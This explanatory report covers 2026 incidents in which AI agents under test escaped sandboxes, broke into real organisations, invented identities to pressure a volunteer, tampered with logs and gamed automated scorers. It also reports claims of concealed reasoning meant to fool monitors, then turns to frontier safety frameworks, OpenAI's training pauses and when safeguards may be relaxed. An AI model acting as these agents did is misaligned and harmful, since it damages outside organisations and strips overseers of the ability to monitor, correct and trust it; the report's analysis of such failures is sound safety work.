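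OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July, the agents' activity took down the package store. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Axios covered the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

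The independent inquiry was narrower than OpenAI's own. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier warnings or the company's security response. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them but could redact what they published.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

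OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

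The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing everything was simulated. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in.

AISI discovered a similar problem on 28 July. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and it stresses that it had switched off the developers' filters against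 hacking and had deliberately allowed internet access.

Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are less exact than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

METR (2026), however, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. At least one case has been alleged outside testing. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a report that an AI agent logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data.

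### What has come out since October

By early November, later disclosures had expanded the list to include an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, a research organisation's private data, and an outside database that an agent had altered (Carlson, 2026, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*). All three cases arose during training or testing.

Outside scrutiny has grown, but developers still set its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report on models that act against their developers' intentions when the stakes are high. They say they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's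 review. They expect different terms in future.

Late in November, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models still under development. Unnamed sources told Axios that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or producing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If true, this would matter because developers rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Neither company has published measurements that would let outsiders check the claim. The same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year.

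### What incident databases can show

Several organisations now collect reports of AI incidents, and it is tempting to treat a growing collection as a measure of growing danger. The number of public reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that become public

Suppose use doubles, the incident rate halves and the share of incidents that becomes public rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The number of incidents stays the same, but public reports triple. Something similar probably happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's break-ins dated back months, but nobody outside the company heard of them until OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look.

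The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident there, the one from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, though Anthropic relied on one of its own models to detect misconduct by others.

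Different investigators also count different things. Anthropic reported six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI reported ten runs in 122, or about one in 12. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across all the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. AISI also counted failed attempts, and had deliberately left the internet open in its runs. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that AISI's tests were nearly 2,000 times as dangerous. A database may also combine several events into one record. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor in which a single entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations over four months and has an AI-generated summary.

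Incident counts for recent months are nearly always too low, because many incidents have yet to be disclosed. The security firm Manifold keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. It listed 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, with a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. An incident that began on 1 September was 59 days old on that date, so with a typical delay it would more likely than not still have been undisclosed. A fall in the latest figures could therefore be due entirely to late disclosure.

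Manifold sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its findings about missing information are useful. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. Without the version, nobody can use the ledger to tell whether newer models behave better than older ones.

An incident database is most useful for showing that something can happen. One well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that agents would never deceive strangers to finish a task. A collection of cases can also reveal shared conditions, such as disabled safeguards and impossible exercises, and gives engineers something to test a proposed control against. To estimate a trend, investigators would instead have to sample a known number of runs at regular intervals and search them the same way each time, much as health agencies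 test sewage for poliovirus rather than waiting for cases of paralysis.

### A security failure or an alignment failure

Many security specialists think the companies neglected basic precautions. Others see a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, and expect the problem to worsen as agents learn to reason covertly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to the security specialists. In a September 2026 essay for their publication, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that known methods of AI control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They use "AI control" to mean measures outside the model, such as restricting and monitoring what it does. They don't think old security methods are enough, because nobody yet knows how to control much more capable agents. They would spend additional money on control before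 alignment. They also concede they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

OpenAI's findings strongly support them. The company already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic likewise says its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked them.

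All of these are companies' own judgements about what would have happened. OpenAI's claim concerns the monitoring system it had in August, after staff had improved its methods with hindsight, and an earlier version might have missed more. An alert also prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff had an alert, traced it to the right tests and let the tests continue. A company can correct that with better rules about who must stop a run, but that is harder than switching on a monitor.

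The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial first published by Bloomberg, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and attributes the incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering, and much less to new capabilities. This describes Anthropic's cases well, since the models used an open connection and guessed weak passwords. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about. When the company closed one route, the agents found another within days. The break-in required both the neglected monitoring and the new ability.

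There is also good evidence for the alignment reading. OpenAI reviewed old transcripts and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one of the relevant training runs went on. Training sometimes rewarded this, because an agent that broke the rules could get the right answer. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and then continued. In AISI's tests, some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Stronger containment would have limited the damage in these cases, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents kept trying to get out. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

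It is less clear that alignment is getting worse from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI measured an increase within a training run, not across generations. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped, but each had a different exercise, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a controlled comparison.

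The July evidence gives little support to the fear that models reason covertly. OpenAI found that its models wrote openly about their attempts at deception, and that they tried to fool automatic scorers but hardly ever human reviewers. The models did tamper with records, however. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages, all small in scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use, which is important because a monitor is of little use if the log it reads has been falsified.

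The two readings partly concern different quantities. Alignment affects how often agents attempt something forbidden, and security affects what share of those attempts succeed. Success in either could have prevented the July break-in, so Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about prevention even if alignment has failed badly. Their preference for control is reasonable in the short term, since a company can isolate a network faster than it can change what a model has learned. But the best control in these accounts is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which works only while that reasoning is honest. If the November reports of concealment prove correct, money spent on control will achieve less, and work on alignment will become more urgent.

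Better investigations could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct, and whether the planned remedies address its causes. Researchers could directly test the claim that alignment is worsening by giving successive models the same tasks, some of them impossible, in the same sealed environment and counting the attempts to break out.

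### Whether safety accumulates

Crawford draws an optimistic lesson from the history of fire. London burned in 1135, 1212 and 1666, and Boston had four great fires between 1711 and 1872. It took many improvements to end such fires. Steam pumps threw more water, hydrants supplied it, and professional brigades replaced rowdy volunteers. The telegraph and later automatic alarms saved minutes, which matter because a fire grows exponentially. Building codes replaced timber with brick and concrete. By the early 1900s richer countries had largely stopped fires from spreading across many blocks, and they then learned from disasters such as the Triangle factory fire of 1911 to provide adequate exits and unlocked doors.

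Crawford expects AI safety to develop in the same way, through many partial measures. He criticises people in the field who reject any proposal that would not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable. He also gives the main objection to his view: some disasters may be too severe to recover and learn from, whereas London could rebuild after the 1666 fire and write better rules. After the Hugging Face inquiry, one of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

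Partial measures are still useful despite this objection. Suppose an unrecoverable disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If nothing changes, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If accumulating safeguards halve the yearly risk every ten years, that chance rises to about 82 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that small improvements can help a great deal even when there is no second attempt. However, more than half of the remaining danger falls in the first ten years, before most of the safeguards exist. Crawford's history leaves out this problem, because cities could survive any single fire and so had time to learn slowly.

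Fire was also an easier problem. Its chemistry hasn't changed since 1666, so brick walls and hydrants still work. An AI safeguard can stop working when a more capable model arrives, as OpenAI's isolated environment did. Partial measures accumulate only if developers add them faster than new abilities make the old ones obsolete. Crawford is right that developers should adopt every measure that helps, but his history does not justify confidence that these measures will be enough together, particularly against harms such as an engineered epidemic.

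For those harms, developers have to learn from near misses what cities learned from fires, and near misses are much easier to ignore. Everyone in London knew the city had burned. At OpenAI, a team saw agents getting onto the internet in May, but when the tests resumed, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents had been doing.

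## Setting conditions for relaxing and restoring AI safeguards

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Most of the commitments in them are "if-then" commitments, which require the developer to have a certain protection in place if a model can do something dangerous. The frameworks contain much less about when a developer may remove a protection, so readers have to infer this from the rules for approving models and amending the frameworks.

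### What the frameworks allow

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to keeping these classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. Anthropic can replace a classifier with a better one and exempt trusted users, but it would have to amend the policy to drop the protection, whatever its test results.

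Anthropic has more freedom to change its other safeguards. It describes them in a Risk Report every three to six months and may then change them if it reports the noteworthy changes. It also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also minimise the risks during development. This implies that OpenAI could drop the extra safeguards for a model that tests below the relevant threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

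Words such as "sufficiently" leave much to the developer's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, though for an earlier version of its policy. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a definition, nobody can tell when a risk has fallen far enough to justify relaxing a safeguard.

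AI companies mostly make this decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report, and the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers an exceptionally capable model, or when the trust asks for one. At OpenAI, the leadership accepts or rejects an internal advisory group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Google DeepMind's framework as it stood in 2025, company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approved a response plan when a model reached an "alert threshold".

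All three companies tie stronger safeguards to growing capability, so a model that crossed a capability threshold would need a retired safeguard again. But these thresholds don't cover every reason to restore safeguards, because a safeguard can also fail while the model stays the same, for example when attackers find a new way around it.

Developers have already loosened some controls. In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a security standard against the theft of its models, and in the same month it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That argument was about risk, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect. The burden on staff played a larger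 part in an earlier change. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of safety tests three days late, and that its next policy lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush them.

### When a competitor lacks the safeguard

A developer may also want to relax a safeguard because a competitor operates without it. The hazard is unchanged, but the developer argues that its own safeguard no longer makes much difference. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had actually changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. The Decoder reports that the adjustment must also not increase the overall level of risk. The clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

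The argument is reasonable only for some hazards. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and one removes its filter against weapons requests. A terrorist can use the unfiltered model, so the other company's filter now prevents much less harm.

The argument fails when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, such as sabotaging work that its developer has given it. Suppose that each company's model has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year. With two such models in use, the chance of at least one disaster is

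1 − 0.99² ≈ 1.99 per cent

and with three it is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97 per cent

The third company adds 0.98 of a percentage point, almost as much as it would with no competitors, so the other companies' carelessness is no reason for it to be careless too.

Even for misuse, a company that relaxes a filter on these grounds should commit to restoring it when the competitor adds one. Otherwise each company can wait for the other to go first, leaving both without a filter.

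### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this pledge with narrower ones for models that could take over the work of all Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it has no duty to do so.

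The first of these commitments lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic stopped training a model because it could not show that the model was safe, and a competitor then caught up, it would no longer have to wait, even though the model would be no safer.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found capability thresholds hard to apply because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

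One company might also be unable to provide some of the protections that more capable models would need. The research organisation RAND describes a security level meant to stop the most capable national intelligence services, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its future requirements loose enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

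GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes its authors' first reaction to the policy as "rather negative", though it acknowledges that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Stelling and colleagues had already raised the main objection to policies of this kind, which is that developers who measure their risk against one another's can all weaken their standards together, each using the others as justification. They also found that many developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, which makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a company has kept its word.

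Anthropic is right that a company should not promise security it cannot provide. But the old pledge already covered that case, because a company that could not provide the safeguards would have had to stop. Anthropic removed the requirement to stop while the hazard remained. It also acted on a forecast, since it writes in its policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

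The new policy does have one useful check. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision, subject to redactions.

A law that penalizes developers for ignoring their own frameworks may still let them change those frameworks easily. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own published frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer may avoid a violation by amending its framework before acting. The fines may also encourage developers to write vaguer promises.

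### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work. It stopped more in August, when it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking ability. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the company's definition of that level. OpenAI stopped work again in September, after a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

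| What OpenAI stopped | What had to happen first | Position by December |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Staff check each type of work and add controls where needed | Resumed in stages |
| Astra work below the new security standard | The work moves to better-isolated systems | Some had resumed by 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Staff strengthen and test the research systems and extend monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
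| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs provide more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, after the September escape | OpenAI's safety standards are met | Resumed after 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety standards are met | Still held back in mid-November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August conditions. Some were easy for an engineer to check, such as whether a run had the required isolation. Amelia Glaese, who leads safety research at OpenAI, said work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The condition for the largest run was much vaguer, because OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment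 would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the run restarted because the evidence was good or because the company had waited long enough.

OpenAI ended the pauses by replacing them with other controls. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continually try to break out of the new environment. Monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

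One of the new rules comes close to a proper reinstatement trigger because it specifies a signal, a time limit and who has to act. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. During the September escape, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

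On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general condition, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but it doubts that an AI safety case can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before release.

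A safety case would help in deciding which controls can be retired, because the developer has to state what the argument for safety depends on. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot reach the internet, it is clear that the block on internet access must stay, and that the run should stop if the model is found to have access. But OpenAI would still be judging its own argument, and in September it had not finished writing the framework for doing so.

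### How an international limit might end

Governments would face the same questions if they agreed to limit AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement could end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement.

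Finke looked at existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies what would show that the treaty had done its work and could end. They mostly set out how a country may leave early. He then rated possible conditions for an AI agreement by how accurately they track the real risk and how easily countries could verify them:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | A main difficulty |
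|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap stays unless all agree | Medium | High | It may outlast the risk |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Countries dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the cap could cause incidents |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It could become more powerful than a member country |
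| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Countries and experts may disagree about what is enough |

These ratings are his own judgements. He considers accuracy the most important quality, which favours the last condition, but that condition also makes it hardest to settle who decides. The countries could appoint a council of experts, but a government worried about mass unemployment might reject the council's verdict if the council considered only rogue AI. Governments might also be more or less cautious than the council, and might not sign if they expected it to overrule them. Companies that would profit from a higher cap would try to meet the letter of any condition, regardless of its purpose.

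Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation drafted conditions for relaxing it, which the member countries would have to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, any country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took. Finke wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

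The proposal is realistic about what governments would sign. A serious weakness is that the cap apparently lapses, with the risk unchanged, if the countries agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. Similarly, the 2016 polio vaccine switch went ahead even though the planners had not met several of their own conditions. A safer rule would keep the cap until the members agreed to change it, but some governments would then refuse to join.

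### Temporary or permanent safeguards

Some people see restrictions on AI systems as a substitute for trust. On this view, developers isolate and monitor a model because nobody can yet verify how it will behave, and they can relax the restrictions once somebody can. OpenAI's practice partly fits this view, since the company relies most on isolation during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and gives the model wider access after later reviews. Finke reports that most proposed international limits are also meant to be temporary.

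Others think some restrictions should be permanent. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, who proposed in 2023 that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability. A more moderate position would allow very capable systems but keep controls on them even if they seemed trustworthy. Banks do something similar when they require two people to approve a large payment, however honest their staff are.

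The first position depends on verification, which would be difficult because the evidence would have to cover situations that nobody had tested. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

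A mathematical proof could cover every input, as the argument for parameterised queries does. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that researchers extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and prove that they meet safety requirements. Many developers treat this as impractical. Other researchers hope to list all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses to produce its answers, but they have not agreed on how to tell when the list is complete enough.

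The system must also be unable to distort the evidence about itself. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests, and that future AI systems may do much of the research behind their own safety assessments. People would need evidence that did not rely on the model's honesty. They would also have to repeat the checks after further training or when the model received new tools. Outside experts would need enough access to confirm the results.

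If researchers did achieve all this, they could relax safeguards against a model's own misconduct, such as constant monitoring of its work. They would have less reason to relax safeguards against misuse, because even a trustworthy model may be unable to tell a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. Safeguards against misuse will probably be needed as long as the model has a dangerous ability and strangers can use it.

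Nobody can yet verify a general-purpose model to this standard, so both sides should want to keep the main safeguards for now. They can still disagree about whether to write down conditions for ending those safeguards. Written conditions let outsiders see when a company departs from them, but they also give the company a target it may learn to meet without becoming safer.

### An illustrative retirement clause

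The clause below is an illustration that no developer has adopted. It applies to a hypothetical small model that a company offers through its own website. The model has no search tool, and the company removed material related to biological weapons from its training text. A filter blocks requests for help with such weapons, but it also blocks some legitimate biology questions.

1. **Hazard.** The model could help a user make a biological weapon. The clause covers only this hazard, this version of the model and the filter's power to block messages.
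2. **Evidence.** Two independent laboratories compare people who use the model without its filter with people who use an ordinary search engine. Both groups plan harmless tasks that require similar skills, with the same documents to consult. At 95 per cent confidence, the model must raise the success rate by less than 5 percentage points.
3. **Irrelevant evidence.** A competitor's lack of a filter does not count, nor does a period without incidents while the filter was on.
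4. **Decision.** A board committee and an outside reviewer must both agree to the removal. Either can refuse.
5. **Staged removal.** The filter stops blocking messages for verified research institutions for three months, then for a tenth of other users for three months, and then for everyone.
6. **Monitoring.** The filter continues to flag messages, and trained staff review them each day. Outside testers attack the model every month.
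7. **Reinstatement trigger.** Blocking resumes for all users within one hour if a reviewer or tester finds that the model has given significant help towards a weapon, or if monitoring stops working. It also resumes before the company retrains the model or gives it a new tool. The safety officer on duty can order this alone.
8. **Standby.** The company keeps the filter up to date and tests the switch every month for as long as it offers the model.

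Both groups in the comparison can consult documents because O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text could still use dangerous passages that a user supplied. If the model made those passages much more useful than they would be on their own, it would fail the test and the filter would stay in place.

The test would be expensive. Suppose that each group contains n people and that 10 per cent of both groups succeed. The upper 95 per cent limit on the model's effect is then approximately

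1.645 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n)

Each laboratory needs about 200 people in each group to bring this below a limit of 5 percentage points, and about 4,900 for a limit of 1 percentage point. The company must choose the limit before the test begins, and it should be lower for a more capable model because the possible harm is greater. Anthropic's experience with its laboratory trial suggests that a new model may be ready before the results are, so the clause applies to a single version.

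Staged removal gives only limited protection against rare attackers. If five of the website's users want to build a weapon, the chance that none of them is in the first tenth of users is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Three months without an incident at that stage would therefore be little evidence of what such people could do with the model. The stage is useful mainly for finding faults in the monitoring and in the switch that restores the filter, so the case for removing the filter has to be based on the earlier tests.
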